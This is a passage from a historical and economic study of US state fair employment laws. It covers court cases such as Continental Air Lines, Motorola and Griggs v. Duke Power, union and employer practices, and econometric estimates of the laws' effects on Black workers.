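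In *Colorado Anti-Discrimination Commission v. Continental Air Lines, Inc.* (1963), Justice Black gave two reasons why the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument. A company hires a pilot in one place, even if he then flies across the country. And the danger of conflicting state rules, which had decided the earlier cases, was "virtually nonexistent". The earlier decisions had assumed that some states could require segregation while others banned it. After *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), no state could require an employer to reject applicants because of their colour, so an airline that did not discriminate would comply with the law in every state.

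Conflicting laws were still on the books not long before. In 1957 Meiners found a South Carolina statute that punished textile employers for letting workers of different races work in the same room. An integrated weaving room that was legal in New York would have been illegal in South Carolina. Justice Black's argument worked because the Constitution now ruled out such laws, so states could differ only in how far they went against discrimination.

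Continental also argued that federal law preempted Colorado's, citing a ban on unjust discrimination by airlines, the Railway Labor Act and presidential orders on government contractors. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a state law with the same purpose as a federal one survives unless it would frustrate that purpose, and that Colorado's law would not. No federal agency had used the aviation statutes to police hiring.

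In the ruling, Black accepted that states might someday impose hiring rules so "onerous, harassing, and conflicting" that an airline could not operate properly. Continental had not claimed that Colorado's law cost it much, so the Court did not have to weigh that kind of burden. The Court also left open what would happen if federal authorities started to regulate hiring, and whether a presidential order could ever displace a state law.

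### What changed in the personnel office

The simplest way for employers to comply was to change their hiring paperwork. Most commissions published lists of questions that employers could and could not ask before hiring. Meiners compared the lists from Massachusetts, Michigan, New Mexico, New York, Oregon, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island.

| Question to an applicant | Rule in the seven states |
|---|---|
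| Name, address, citizenship, education, experience | Allowed in all |
| Race, religion, national origin, place of birth | Banned in all |
| Request for a photograph | Banned in all |
| Name before a court changed it | Banned in all |
| Regular attendance at a house of worship | Allowed except in Michigan and Pennsylvania |
| Colour of hair and eyes | Expressly allowed in five |
| Languages the applicant speaks fluently | Allowed in four |
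| Age | Banned only in Massachusetts, though no state let employers demand a birth certificate |

In Massachusetts and Oregon, an employer could tell applicants that the firm worked Monday to Saturday, but not that it worked on Rosh Hashanah and Yom Kippur. Meiners thought this distinction made little sense, since the first statement also tells an observant Jew that he would have to work on his Sabbath.

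A firm hiring in all seven states could still have used a single form by leaving out every question that any of the states banned. The form would have kept the questions that bear on most jobs. For the few jobs where background mattered, the employer could ask for an exception. New York's commission, for example, let public schools require that foreign-language teachers come from the country whose language they taught.

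Some employers didn't change their application forms. Colorado's commission found that Continental's form asked for the applicant's race and required a photograph, contrary to the commission's rules. This information would have let the airline screen out Black pilots before meeting them.

Private employment agencies in New York seem to have changed more slowly than the law's supporters hoped. The 1946 survey of agencies specialising in office jobs found that only about a quarter complied. Later evidence from a wider area is more encouraging. JTA's *Jewish Vocational Agencies Report Reduction in Employment Bias* describes a March 1955 survey of 2,053 applicants by Jewish vocational agencies in 16 American and Canadian cities. In American cities without a fair employment law, 40 percent of applicants who had also registered with a private agency had been asked about their religion there, compared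 with about 4 percent in cities with a law.

The difference is large and fits what the laws required. It may overstate their effect, since the cities that adopted them probably tolerated such questions less to begin with. It also concerns religion, which was easier than race to protect by barring questions. An employer who could not ask might never learn that an applicant was Jewish, but he would learn that an applicant was Black at the interview, and Meiners believed that most employers interviewed people before hiring them.

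The law also limited what employers could ask agencies to find, but in most of the South the public employment service still sorted jobs by race. Hill (1962), in *Patterns of Employment Discrimination*, reported that state employment offices in Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Mississippi and the Carolinas labelled every job order by race and referred applicants accordingly, and that the federal government paid the whole cost.

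Many employment agencies said they discriminated because they feared losing the employers they served, and many employers said they did so because they feared the reactions of their staff and customers. Meiners cites a study that found no connection between shoppers' prejudice and their buying habits. The law let managers tell staff who objected that they had no choice, and in most states managers could also ask the commission for help. New Jersey's state agency pursued 18 job complaints in its first five months, including two against employees who had refused to work with Black colleagues, according to the letter to the governor that the Hawaii Legislative Reference Bureau reprinted.

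Some companies did more than revise their forms. Elmer Carter of New York's commission described a large life insurance company that appointed a Black personnel officer to make sure that people it had previously excluded got a fair chance. A state inquiry in 1938 had found that Black workers were largely shut out of insurance jobs. But Carter chose the example as evidence that the law was working, and the appointment alone does not show how many Black clerks the company then hired.

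### General Motors and the hotels

An employer could remove every question about race from its forms, advertise to everyone, and still hire no Black workers. New York's highest court recognised a version of this problem in 1954, when it upheld a finding of religious discrimination based on persistent questions about a woman's maiden name. Carle reports that the judges observed that employers intent on breaking the law would use "subtle and elusive" methods.

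In the General Motors case, New York's commission had asked only that the company recruit more widely for its office jobs. This addressed a real cause of the lack of Black office workers, since a company that recruits through its white clerks and usual schools may receive no Black applications. But a company can advertise in new places and still hire the same kinds of people, and the commission set no number of hires by which to judge the result.

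New York's hotels agreed to do more. They already employed many Black workers, but few in white-collar jobs, so the main barrier was promotion. Over several years, the commission, unions and community groups persuaded the hotels to train entry-level workers for better positions. The hotels also paid for an industry-wide committee on hiring and promotion, with its own staff and a plan of action.

The hotel agreement had two advantages over the General Motors recommendation. Hotels did not have to find Black applicants, because the people they were to train already worked for them, and a committee with paid staff could keep pressing after the commission had turned to other cases. Carle does not report how many workers the hotels promoted, so the agreement is better evidence that the industry changed how it managed its staff than that workers got better jobs. The agreement also came late, as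 Carle's source is the commission's report for 1965, twenty years after the law took effect.

### Craft unions

After *Corsi*, a state could order a union to admit Black members, but many craft unions found ways to avoid admitting them. In the building trades, a union often decided who got work because contractors hired through its hall. A Black electrician outside the union might never get to apply to a contractor, so he would have no employer to file a complaint against.

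Connecticut's commission ordered a local of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers to stop excluding a Black applicant because of his race. The local appealed twice and lost. Its members then voted against admitting him, this time citing his lack of a sponsor and a job with a union contractor. A court held the local in contempt and fined it $1,000, plus $250 for every further week of discrimination. Meiners praised the court for penalizing the union financially, which he thought would hurt it most, and for warning other unions that it was serious.

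At that time, Wisconsin's Industrial Commission could publish its findings but not enforce them. When a Milwaukee local refused a transfer to Willie Blue, a Black member of a sister local in Gary, Indiana, the commission published its findings and recommended that the local take him. The local then offered Blue a membership that would let him work only for his current employer for six months while it "investigated" him. The commission accepted this, but a Milwaukee court ordered the local to stop limiting his employment.

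According to Meiners, some railway unions that had refused even to attend the wartime federal committee's hearings later admitted members of every race in New York, where the state could enforce its law. He took this as evidence that compulsion worked. Elsewhere, however, Hill found the Brotherhood of Railway and Steamship Clerks running more than 150 all-Black local lodges in 1962, with separate seniority lists that restricted which jobs their members could move into. Hill's northern examples came from Chicago and St. Louis, in states that had passed enforceable laws only the year before.

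Unions, like employers, could change their rules without changing who got the work. The Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen removed the words "Caucasian Only" from its constitution in 1959. Hill reported that it still excluded Black brakemen in most cities, often by having the railway classify them as porters and then rejecting them as outside its trade. In the same article, he wrote that building-trades unions kept Black workers off the major construction projects in every large American city, with few exceptions. That included cities in New York and New Jersey, where state law had banned union discrimination for seventeen years. Hill was campaigning for a federal law that would cover unions, and he did not compare states. But a separate survey cited by Meiners found that only half of 34 large unions regularly treated all races equally, and that craft unions were the worst offenders.

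### Companies that operated in several states

A company with plants in both the North and the South could adopt one hiring policy or let each plant follow local custom. General Motors' and Ford's southern plants followed local custom. Michigan, where both companies were based, had an enforceable fair employment law from 1955. Hill reported in 1962 that Black workers at General Motors plants in Georgia, and at Ford plants in Atlanta, Memphis, Norfolk and Dallas, worked almost entirely as sweepers, janitors and toilet attendants. At one General Motors plant in Atlanta, guards kept Black people from entering the hiring office to apply.

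The US Commission on Civil Rights, a federal fact-finding body, had visited two car assembly plants in Atlanta and seen much the same thing. It ruled out a lack of qualified applicants as the explanation, because assembly work was at most semi-skilled, required little education and paid well for the area. A northern law could therefore govern a company's northern plants without changing what the company did in Georgia.

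Other companies showed that a uniform policy was possible. By 1952 International Harvester and Firestone had banned discrimination at their plants in Memphis, where no law required it. Davis presents this as voluntary progress but does not give the number of Black workers in skilled jobs there. Home-state law does not explain the policy either, since Harvester was based in Chicago and Firestone in Akron, Ohio, and neither Illinois nor Ohio had passed a fair employment law by then. Chicago had an ordinance covering private employers, but Akron's was only a statement of policy.

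Cleveland's experience suggests that few firms would have followed Harvester and Firestone voluntarily. In 1950–51 the city's business leaders ran a well-publicised campaign against job discrimination, hoping to head off a compulsory ordinance. The campaign changed so little that the city turned to compulsion.

Federal pressure was still a weak alternative to state law. Government contractors had promised since the war not to discriminate, and for national companies with defence contracts that promise covered southern plants too. Yet the Commission on Civil Rights sampled manufacturing plants in Atlanta, Baltimore and Detroit and found no appreciable difference between contractors and other firms, either in the share of Black workers or in the jobs they held. In July 1961 the NAACP complained about major southern textile companies to the committee that enforced President Kennedy's new order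 on contractors. Hill reported in March 1962 that nothing had changed. He blamed the fact that no statute backed the committee, though it had had only a year to act. General Motors' Chevrolet division in Atlanta had recently promoted four Black workers to production jobs, its first such promotions there, and Hill credited the NAACP.

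## Whether the state laws improved Black workers' jobs and pay

Economists have compared states that passed fair employment laws with states that did not, because changes at single firms do not show whether the laws got Black workers as a group better jobs or higher pay. But the two groups of states already differed. Chen found that richer states were much more likely to pass a law, and states with larger Black populations were less likely to. *The Political Economy of State-Level Fair Employment Laws, 1940-1964* (Collins 2003) counted low unemployment as a further, weaker influence on passage. Black workers in a rich state with plenty of jobs might have done relatively well without any law. If they earned more in New York than in Missouri in 1950, the difference could have come from New York's law or its economy.

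States also passed these laws while northern labour markets were changing fast. The war drew Black workers into factories that had excluded them, the wartime committee pressed defence employers to hire them, and more than a million Black southerners moved north and west in the 1940s. Comparing New York alone before and after its law would not separate the law's effect from these changes.

### Three comparisons in one

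To separate the laws' effects from other influences, Collins applied a method called triple difference to individual census records from 1940 to 1960. The method combines comparisons between the periods before and after a law passed, between states that passed a law and states that did not, and between Black and white workers.

In words, take how much more Black workers gained than white workers in the states with a law. Then subtract how much more Black workers gained than white workers in the states without one. In symbols,

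$$\text{DDD} = (\Delta B_L - \Delta W_L) - (\Delta B_N - \Delta W_N)$$

where $\Delta B$ is the change in an outcome, such as pay, for Black workers, $\Delta W$ is the change for white workers, $L$ marks the states with a law and $N$ the states without. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Average weekly pay (invented) | 1940 | 1950 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black workers, states with a law | $20 | $46 | $26 |
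| White workers, states with a law | $36 | $60 | $24 |
| Black workers, states without a law | $20 | $42 | $22 |
| White workers, states without a law | $34 | $57 | $23 |

$$\text{DDD} = (26 - 24) - (22 - 23) = 2 - (-1) = 3$$

Black workers gained $26 a week in the states with a law and $22 elsewhere, so at most $4 of the $26 could be due to the law. White workers also gained $1 more in the states with a law, probably because the economy there was stronger. Subtracting that dollar leaves $3 a week.

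Economists usually make this calculation with a regression on individual records, which lets them adjust for age, schooling and other traits. They also tend to compare percentage gains, because a $3 raise matters more to someone earning $20 than to someone earning $36.

The $3 measures the effect of the law only if the gap between Black and white workers would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups of states. The method removes the effects of anything that helped everyone in New York or helped Black workers everywhere. It can't remove the effects of something that helped Black workers in particular, mainly in the states that passed laws, and war production is the obvious candidate. The census came only once a decade, so the whole war and the first five years of New York's law fall between the same two counts.

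Migration could push the estimate the other way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law raises the weekly pay of every Black worker in a state from $42 to $45, and that southerners then move in until they make up a fifth of the state's Black workers. If the newcomers earn $30, the average is $0.8 \times 45 + 0.2 \times 30 = 42$ dollars, the same as before the law. The average would show no effect even though every Black worker who already lived there earns more. This is a reason to study migration as well, which Collins added to his outcomes in the published version of his article.

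### Women gained more than men, and early laws did more than late ones

Collins estimated how the laws affected Black workers' income, unemployment, labour force participation (the share of people working or looking for work), occupations and industries, relative to white workers. In a conference version of the study, Collins called the effects on Black men "small or negligible" and those on Black women "somewhat stronger". The published article also reported stronger effects for women than for men, and said that the laws of the 1940s appeared to have done more than those of the 1950s.

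The evidence on men is closer to Herbert Hill's view that the laws had failed than to Elmer Carter's confidence in them. This isn't true of the evidence on women, about whom neither Hill nor Carter had made a separate argument.

Black women probably gained more than Black men because employers had excluded them from more kinds of work. In 1940 nearly 60 percent of employed Black women were domestic servants and another 11 percent were farm labourers, while only 9 percent of white women did either kind of work. Employers barred Black women from almost all clerical and sales jobs. The fair employment laws hardly applied to private households, but they covered the offices, shops and factories that had turned Black women away. A maid who became a machine operator changed both her occupation and her pay. Black men in northern cities were more likely to have factory jobs already. Many of the better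 jobs still closed to them were in the skilled trades, where craft unions had found ways around the laws.

Rising wages for service work, rather than the laws, may explain part of the women's gains. In *The Wage Gains of African-American Women in the 1940s*, Bailey and Collins found that a sharp rise in the relative wages of service workers was the largest single factor bringing Black women's wages closer to white women's in that decade, because many Black women still held service jobs. Better education and moves to better-paid occupations and regions also explained a significant part. A rise in service wages that was the same everywhere would not affect Collins's triple difference. But if service wages rose faster in New York than in Missouri, perhaps because New York's factories were hiring maids away, his estimate of the law's effect would include some of that rise.

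The difference between the decades may come partly from timing. By the 1950 census, the New York and New Jersey laws had been in force for about five years, and most of the Black workers covered by the 1940s laws lived in those two states. The Michigan and Pennsylvania laws had been in force for about as long by the 1960 census. But California and Ohio, which had large Black populations, passed their laws only in 1959, and the 1960 census asked about income in 1959, so those two laws had almost no time to affect the answers.

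A fair employment law may also achieve more in a boom, because a company with vacancies can hire Black workers without turning anyone else away. Donohue and Heckman (1991), in *Continuous Versus Episodic Change*, found only two periods between 1920 and 1990 in which Black Americans gained economically on white Americans, the 1940s and the decade after 1964. New York's law may have worked better in the 1940s because employers needed workers. The boom may also have helped Black workers more in the industrial Northeast than elsewhere, in which case Collins's estimates for the 1940s are too high.

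Fitzgerald (2024), in *Revisiting the Impacts of Anti-Discrimination Employment Protections on American Businesses*, expects the effects of these laws to grow as the laws age, because states need time to learn how to enforce them and hiring norms change slowly. He cites Collins's results for the early states as consistent with this. Such growth would help explain why those states were ahead by 1960, but not why new laws had larger effects in the 1940s than in the 1950s. New York's larger budget might explain some of that difference.

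### Other estimates and why they differ

Landes did the earliest econometric work in *The Effect of State Fair Employment Laws on the Economic Position of Nonwhites* (1967) and *The Economics of Fair Employment Laws* (1968). Chen reads the two articles as evidence that the laws were modestly effective in opening jobs to Black workers. Landes studied "nonwhites", a census category that also included Asian Americans and Native Americans. The broader category makes little difference in New York, but more in Washington or New Mexico.

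Neumark and Stock (2001), in *The Effects of Race and Sex Discrimination Laws*, studied a longer period. They used the introduction of state laws, and then of federal law in states that had none of their own, to compare Black men, Black women and white women with white men. They concluded that race discrimination laws raised Black workers' relative employment and earnings overall, though by less than other researchers had reported. They found little benefit for Black men's earnings, which agrees with Collins. The published version, *The Labor Market Effects of Sex and Race Discrimination Laws* (2006), is more cautious and reports "some evidence" of higher relative earnings for Black workers.

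Neumark and Stock also separated race discrimination laws from state laws that required equal pay for women. In their 2001 version, the sex discrimination and equal pay laws raised the relative earnings of Black and white women but lowered their relative employment. An employer who has to pay women more may hire fewer of them. Many Black women lived under both race discrimination and equal pay laws, so comparing them with men without accounting for equal pay laws could make a raise from an equal pay law look like an effect of a fair employment law. Comparing Black women with white women in the same state largely avoids this problem.

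A fair employment law could in principle have the same side effect. An employer can hide a refusal to hire more easily than unequal pay, since the rejected applicant rarely knows who got the job. Some employers might have raised Black workers' pay and then hired fewer of them. Neumark and Stock (2001) found that relative Black employment rose, which is mild evidence against this.

Using company accounts, Greene and Shenoy (2022), in *How Do Anti-discrimination Laws Affect Firm Performance and Financial Policies?*, found that companies' operating profits fell after their states passed fair employment laws, and that the companies then took on less debt. If that is right, the laws cost employers money, which would suggest that they changed more than the wording of application forms, but would not show that the money went to Black workers.

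Fitzgerald reanalysed the same data and found that the results depended on a flaw in the usual method for studying laws that states pass at different times. The method averages many comparisons, some of which compare states that have just passed a law with states that already have one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that New York's law raised Black workers' weekly pay by $1 by 1950 and by $3 by 1960, that Michigan's 1955 law raised it by $2 by 1960, and that nothing else changed. Black workers' weekly pay then rose by $2 in both states during the 1950s, so comparing Michigan with New York gives an effect of zero. If New York's effect had reached $4 by 1960, the comparison would wrongly suggest that Michigan's law had lowered pay by $1.

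In Greene and Shenoy's data, between 21 and 36 percent of the individual effects had negative weights in the average. Fitzgerald used two newer methods that avoid this problem. With Greene and Shenoy's method, the estimated fall in operating profitability was 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points. With one of the newer methods, it was only 0.2 to 0.4 points. With the other, it was still 0.7 or 0.8 points, but the estimate became too imprecise to use after adjusting for trends in each state. None of the new estimates was statistically significant, and the estimated effect on companies' workforce growth was not significant under any of the methods.

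Fitzgerald removed the evidence for a loss of profit but did not prove that there was none. His second method gives an estimate of −0.8 points with a standard error of 0.5, which is compatible with a fall of 1.8 points or a slight rise. These estimates give little support to the business lobby's prediction that the laws would damage companies, but they are too imprecise to rule out a small loss.

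The same flaw may affect estimates of what workers gained. After 1964, federal law applied in every state, so Neumark and Stock could compare newly covered states only with states that already had a law. If the older state laws were still becoming more effective, this comparison would make the federal law look weaker than it was. Estimates of the 1950s laws that used New York for comparison would be too low for the same reason. That could explain some of the gap between the decades.

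### The South after 1964

Federal law reached workers in the South who had never had a state fair employment law. The clearest evidence of its effect comes from South Carolina, where a 1915 law had segregated the textile mills and the state labour department published annual figures on workers by race and sex. Heckman and Payner (1989) used these figures in *Determining the Impact of Federal Antidiscrimination Policy on the Economic Status* to track Black workers' share of textile jobs from 1910 onwards. The share stayed low and flat through two world wars, the Depression and the booms of the 1920s and 1950s. It began to rise sharply in 1965, when the employment section of the Civil Rights Act took effect.

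The state's figures came from employers, who had reasons to lie. Before 1965 a mill might have hidden Black workers from officials who enforced segregation, and afterwards it might have exaggerated their number to satisfy federal officials. Heckman and Payner checked the figures against the census, which surveyed workers instead of firms, and found the same jump in Black employment.

| Census year | Black men in South Carolina textiles | Black women in South Carolina textiles | Black share of all textile workers |
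|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 5,128 | 277 | 5% |
| 1950 | 6,113 | 506 | 5% |
| 1960 | 6,513 | 401 | 5% |
| 1970 | 16,585 | 9,575 | 18% |

The number of Black women in the mills rose nearly twenty-four-fold in ten years, while the number of Black men rose about two and a half times. Women also gained more than men in Collins's northern results, and in both cases they had started from almost complete exclusion.

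Heckman and Payner tested the federal explanation by trying to rule out the others. Black schooling had improved for decades without changing the mills' hiring, so it can't explain a sudden break in 1965. The labour shortage is harder to rule out. Textile output was growing fast in the 1960s, the decline of farming had reduced the usual supply of white recruits, and most economists who had studied the mills thought the shortage had integrated them. On that view, federal law only gave mill owners an excuse to do what they already wanted, much as Carter said New York's law had helped willing managers. But the mills had stayed white through earlier shortages, in both world wars and in the 1950s. A shortage may have made integration easier for the owners in 1965, but it had never been enough to bring it about.

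The federal government also put far more pressure on the mills than most northern commissions put on any employer. In 1965 alone, workers filed more than 140 charges of discrimination against textile firms in the Carolinas. The new Equal Employment Opportunity Commission held widely publicised hearings on the industry in late 1966 and early 1967. The mills sold a significant share of their output to the government, so it could threaten to withhold contracts, and New York's commission had no comparable threat. In 1968 three large textile companies briefly lost contracts because they had not complied.

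The effect was uneven even in South Carolina. Heckman and Payner found little sign of federal influence in industries that arrived after 1945, where Black workers' gains seemed to come from the market and better qualifications. The law made the most difference in old industries that had openly excluded Black workers.

Economists disagree about how much of this holds nationally. James Smith and Finis Welch argued that better schooling and migration drove Black workers' progress, because the racial wage gap narrowed as fast in the twenty years before 1960 as in the twenty years after. Donohue and Heckman replied that the gains came in bursts. Migration from the South nearly stopped around 1965, and schooling accounted for only 15 to 20 percent of Black workers' relative earnings gains between 1960 and 1980, so the two together leave a considerable part of the progress after 1964 unexplained.

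The remaining gains were not necessarily due to federal antidiscrimination law. In 1966, Congress extended the minimum wage to farms, restaurants, nursing homes and other services that employed nearly a third of Black workers. *Minimum Wages and Racial Inequality* (Derenoncourt and Montialoux, 2019) found that this extension played a critical role in narrowing the racial earnings gap in the late 1960s and early 1970s. It is a strong alternative explanation for the national gains, but not for those in the South Carolina mills, because federal minimum wage law had covered factories since 1938.

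Studies of government contractors also give reason for caution about pay. According to Donohue and Heckman, they show that Black employment grew faster at contractors than at other firms, but don't convincingly estimate the overall effect on Black workers' wages. If Black workers can easily move between similar firms, a contractor under pressure to employ more of them can hire them from its neighbours without raising wages much. The same could have happened in the North, where the laws exempted small employers. A machinist who left a four-man workshop for a large factory would count as a success for the law even if his pay barely changed, which may be one reason the estimated effects on men's earnings are so small.

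The southern gains suggest that a law can change hiring quickly, but they don't show that the northern laws were badly designed. The South Carolina mills employed only 401 Black women in 1960, so almost any enforcement would have produced a large percentage gain, whereas many northern factories had already hired Black workers during the war. The federal government could also withhold contracts, and no one can say what a commission like New York's would have achieved in South Carolina without that power.

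Research on women's pay supports the idea that federal law achieved more in states that had done nothing themselves. Bailey, Helgerman and Stuart found that after federal law took effect, women's wages rose 4 percent more than men's in the 28 states that had no equal pay law of their own. For race, Heckman and Payner report that between 1960 and 1980 Black men's wages caught up with white men's almost twice as fast in the South as elsewhere. This may be because northern laws had already achieved part of what the federal law later achieved in the South. But it could also have happened if the northern laws had done almost nothing, because southern employers had discriminated more openly and had more to change.

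After Congress acted in 1964, Black men's wages continued to rise relative to white men's outside the South, though at roughly half the southern rate. Nearly all Black workers outside the South already lived in states with fair employment laws, so this is mild evidence against the view that those laws had left little for a federal law to do. It is uncertain how much of the gain came from the federal law, because schooling was also improving and the minimum wage was reaching more workers.

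## From proving a motive to judging hiring rules by their effects

How much a fair employment law could help Black workers depended partly on what counted as discrimination. The foreman in Buffalo broke New York's law by turning the machinist away for being Black. Lawyers now call this *disparate treatment*, which is shown by an employer's motive for treating someone differently. *Disparate impact* is discrimination shown by the unequal effect of a neutral rule that the job does not require.

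Suppose an office-cleaning company hires only people with a high school diploma. The manager adopted the rule to get through applications faster. Of 100 white applicants, 70 have a diploma, and of 100 Black applicants, 40 do. There is no disparate treatment, because the manager has no racial motive and applies the rule to everyone. But there is disparate impact, because the rule excludes 60 Black applicants and only 30 white ones, and cleaners don't need a diploma to do the job. If the company were hiring bookkeepers and could show that they needed the schooling, the rule would be lawful despite the same figures.

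Hiring software can also exclude one group more than another without anyone intending it, and today's state AI laws differ on whether to test for motive or for effects.

### Intent in New York

In 1948 New York's commission took the position that a violation did not require intent, although it would consider an employer's good faith when choosing a remedy. Carle treats this as an early form of disparate impact. The obvious alternative was to require proof of motive, since the labour relations boards whose procedure the commission had copied were then working out how to prove an employer's true motive for dismissing union members.

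The 1948 position is ambiguous, however. An employer who rejects Black salesmen because he expects customers to object may bear them no ill will, but he still treats them differently because of their race. The commission may have meant only that such an employer broke the law. A 1949 law review note cited by Carle refers to discrimination without "malice or intention", as if the two were much the same. But the note also suggested using statistics as evidence and requiring employers to justify rejecting qualified applicants, as courts later did.

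The 1954 maiden-name case, in which New York's highest court upheld the commission, depended on how to prove intent. Rue Lehds had answered an advertisement for a secretary at Helena Holland's employment agency. The application form asked whether her name had ever changed, and she wrote that her family name had been Winston. Holland then asked about the religion of a former employer, the maiden name of that employer's wife ("What sort of name is that?"), and Lehds's own national origin. The commission ordered Holland to stop asking such questions and to keep records of how she handled applications.

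Holland argued that none of her questions necessarily showed a discriminatory purpose. In *Holland v. Edwards*, Judge Fuld (1954) accepted that a question about a changed name could be innocent in another setting, but held that the commission could reasonably judge the questions together. He reasoned that because employers hide their motives, the commission had to be free to infer them. He added that asking a forbidden question was itself an offence, even if the agency had not refused to refer the applicant to an employer.

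Carle thinks the decision blurred the line between intent and effect. It made a motive easier to prove, but Fuld was still looking for one. His reasoning would not have helped a worker rejected under a neutral rule with no hidden purpose.

The commission came closer to disparate impact in two cases, both after Congress had passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In the first, it was helping to open a sheet metal apprenticeship programme after the union had kept out Black workers. A state court had approved an independent aptitude test as part of the remedy. The commission worked with New York University on a written test, and one of 65 Black candidates passed. The commission had the university redesign the test, and 11 of 33 Black and Puerto Rican candidates for the next class passed.

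The pass rate rose from under 2 percent to 33 percent, although the second group was made up of different people and included Puerto Ricans. The commission had helped develop the first test, so nobody had designed it to exclude Black candidates. The commission treated the unequal result as reason enough to change the test, though it did not rule the test unlawful.

The second case began in 1966, when Shellman Johnson, an experienced Black hotel worker, complained about a hotel on Manhattan's East Side. The hotel considered only applicants who had worked for at least five years in another East Side hotel, and few if any Black workers had. The investigating commissioner concluded that the rule "can only be considered a prohibition against the employment of Negroes". This was a disparate impact argument, because the commissioner relied on whom the rule kept out, not on why the hotel adopted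 it.

### Motorola's five-minute test

The state case that influenced Congress came from Illinois, whose fair employment law dated only from 1961. In July 1963 Leon Myart, a Black man trained to repair radios and televisions, applied for a job testing and adjusting television sets on the production line at Motorola's plant in Franklin Park, near Chicago. A receptionist gave him a five-minute general ability test. Motorola required a score of six, which one of the test's developers said 68 percent of the population would reach. The company recorded Myart's score as four.

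Myart complained to the state commission that he had passed Motorola's test and been rejected because of his race. Conciliation never began because Motorola insisted on bringing a stenographer, which the commission's rules did not allow. At the hearing, Motorola did not produce Myart's test paper. The company later explained that it destroyed the papers after recording the scores because 20,000 applicants a year took the test. A commission official had given Myart the same test that September, and he had scored seven.

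In February 1964 the hearing examiner ruled for Myart on two grounds. The first was disparate treatment, because Myart had passed the test and Motorola's reason for rejecting him was therefore false. The examiner also found that the test did not give "culturally deprived" and disadvantaged groups an equal chance to qualify. This was disparate impact, and it would have ruled out the test even if Motorola had marked every paper honestly.

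The examiner did not need the second ground, because he had already found that Myart passed. Myart's complaint had not challenged the test, and the examiner relied on books and articles that nobody had put in evidence. Kovarsky (1966), in *The Harlequinesque Motorola Decision and Its Implications*, considered the ruling on the test little more than a passing remark. He also doubted that Illinois law allowed an examiner to ban a practice the complaint had not mentioned.

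Three more decisions followed, and none of them adopted the examiner's view of the test.

| Decision | Did Myart pass? | Was the test itself unlawful? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing examiner, February 1964 | Yes | Yes | Motorola must offer him the job and stop using the test |
| Illinois commission, November 1964 | Yes, and Motorola falsified his score | Not decided | Motorola must stop discriminating and pay him $1,000 |
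| Cook County circuit court, 1965 | Upheld the commission's finding | Not decided | No payment, because the commission had no power to award damages |
| Illinois Supreme Court, 1966 | Not proved | Not decided | Motorola won |

The Illinois Supreme Court thought that falsifying the score would have taken at least two employees, one to enter it on the application form and another in the company's central records. It also accepted expert evidence that people usually score higher when they repeat the test, so a seven in September was consistent with a four in July. The court reasoned that if Myart had failed, Motorola had rejected him for a reason that applied to everyone with his score, and he had no case. The court was judging Motorola's treatment of Myart rather than the test's effects, though by then the dispute was no longer about whether the test was fair.

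The Senate debated the case in the spring of 1964, when only the examiner had ruled. Senator John Tower feared that the ruling would lead a federal agency to regulate employers' tests. According to Carle, senators garbled the facts and grossly distorted the ruling.

Critics of disparate impact still tend to leave out the finding that Myart had passed the test. *Title VII's Classification Bar* (Morenoff 2026), for example, describes the examiner as barring the test because fewer Black applicants passed it, and does not mention that finding. But its account of the debate is strong evidence of what the Senate wanted. No senator on either side defended the examiner's policy. The bill's supporters argued that it could not lead to such a ruling, while its opponents replied that a federal official or judge would find a way to issue one.

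Congress responded with the Tower amendment, which allows employers to act on the results of a "professionally developed ability test" that is not "designed, intended or used to discriminate". The words "designed" and "intended" refer to motive, but "used" could also cover a test that excludes people unintentionally. The amendment does not specify whether a test must measure something needed for the job, and it does not cover other hiring rules, such as diploma or experience requirements.

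Senator Everett Dirksen negotiated a second change, which let a court order a remedy only if the employer had "intentionally" engaged in an unlawful practice. Morenoff argues that this word won over the undecided senators and so saved the Act. In November, four months after the Act became law, the Illinois commission declined to rule on the test, and it never adopted the ruling that Congress had legislated against.

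### Griggs v. Duke Power

Title VII, the employment part of the Act, banned discrimination but did not define it (Selmi, 2023, *From Disparate Impact to Protecting White Men and Their Interests*). Congress left the definition to the courts. In 1966 the new Equal Employment Opportunity Commission issued guidelines that called for job-related tests. It also took the view that an employer broke the law by using standards that had a demonstrable racial effect and no convincing business reason.

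Shortly before Title VII took effect in 1965, Duke Power, a southern electricity company, introduced a high school diploma requirement and intelligence tests for unskilled jobs. At most four of the fourteen Black workers at the plant could meet the new requirements. The timing suggested that the company wanted to keep Black workers out of better jobs. But Duke Power denied this and pointed out that it helped pay for employees' schooling. Carle doubts that a southern court would have ruled against the company on motive.

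Lawyers from the NAACP and the Legal Defense Fund (LDF), a separate organisation the NAACP had founded, therefore argued that the requirements were unlawful because of their effect. The workers sued in October 1966. The exhibits in the court record, LDF's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company Appendix*, include guidelines on employment testing.

The workers lost in the trial court, but other courts were beginning to accept the same argument. In 1970 a federal judge in California ruled against an employer that refused to hire people with arrest records, even if they had never been convicted. The employer applied the policy equally to everyone, but the police arrested Black people far more often, and the employer could not show that it needed the policy.

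In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not require a diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test when neither had a significant connection to doing the job well. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the Act also banned practices that were "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". His opinion cited the Motorola case, and New York's attorney general filed a brief supporting the workers.

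The legal test that grew out of *Griggs* has three steps. The workers must first show that a rule excludes one group disproportionately. The employer must then show that the rule measures something the job requires. If the employer shows this, the workers can still win by proposing another test that predicts performance equally well and excludes fewer of them. As *The Accumulation of Disadvantages* notes, *Griggs* never requires a firm to hire someone who cannot do the job adequately, though it does impose costs on employers.

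In 1989 the Supreme Court made it much easier for employers to justify hiring rules that had unequal effects. Congress reversed that decision in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII and required such rules to be job related and "consistent with business necessity". Workers still rarely win these cases, because they have to identify the exact rule responsible and prove its effect with statistics. The provision is still law, but the federal government has retreated from enforcing it since 2025.

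### Did the states or the federal agency devise the doctrine?

Hugh Davis Graham, a historian of civil rights policy, argued in *The Civil Rights Era* (1990) that the federal agency was "prepared to defy Title VII's restrictions" and build case law that would let it judge effects and disregard intent. Carle replies that the agency did not need to invent this approach, because the Urban League and Elmer Carter's commission in New York had already opposed practices that kept Black workers out, whatever the motive. Civil rights activists who joined the federal agency or sued under the new Act then continued that work.

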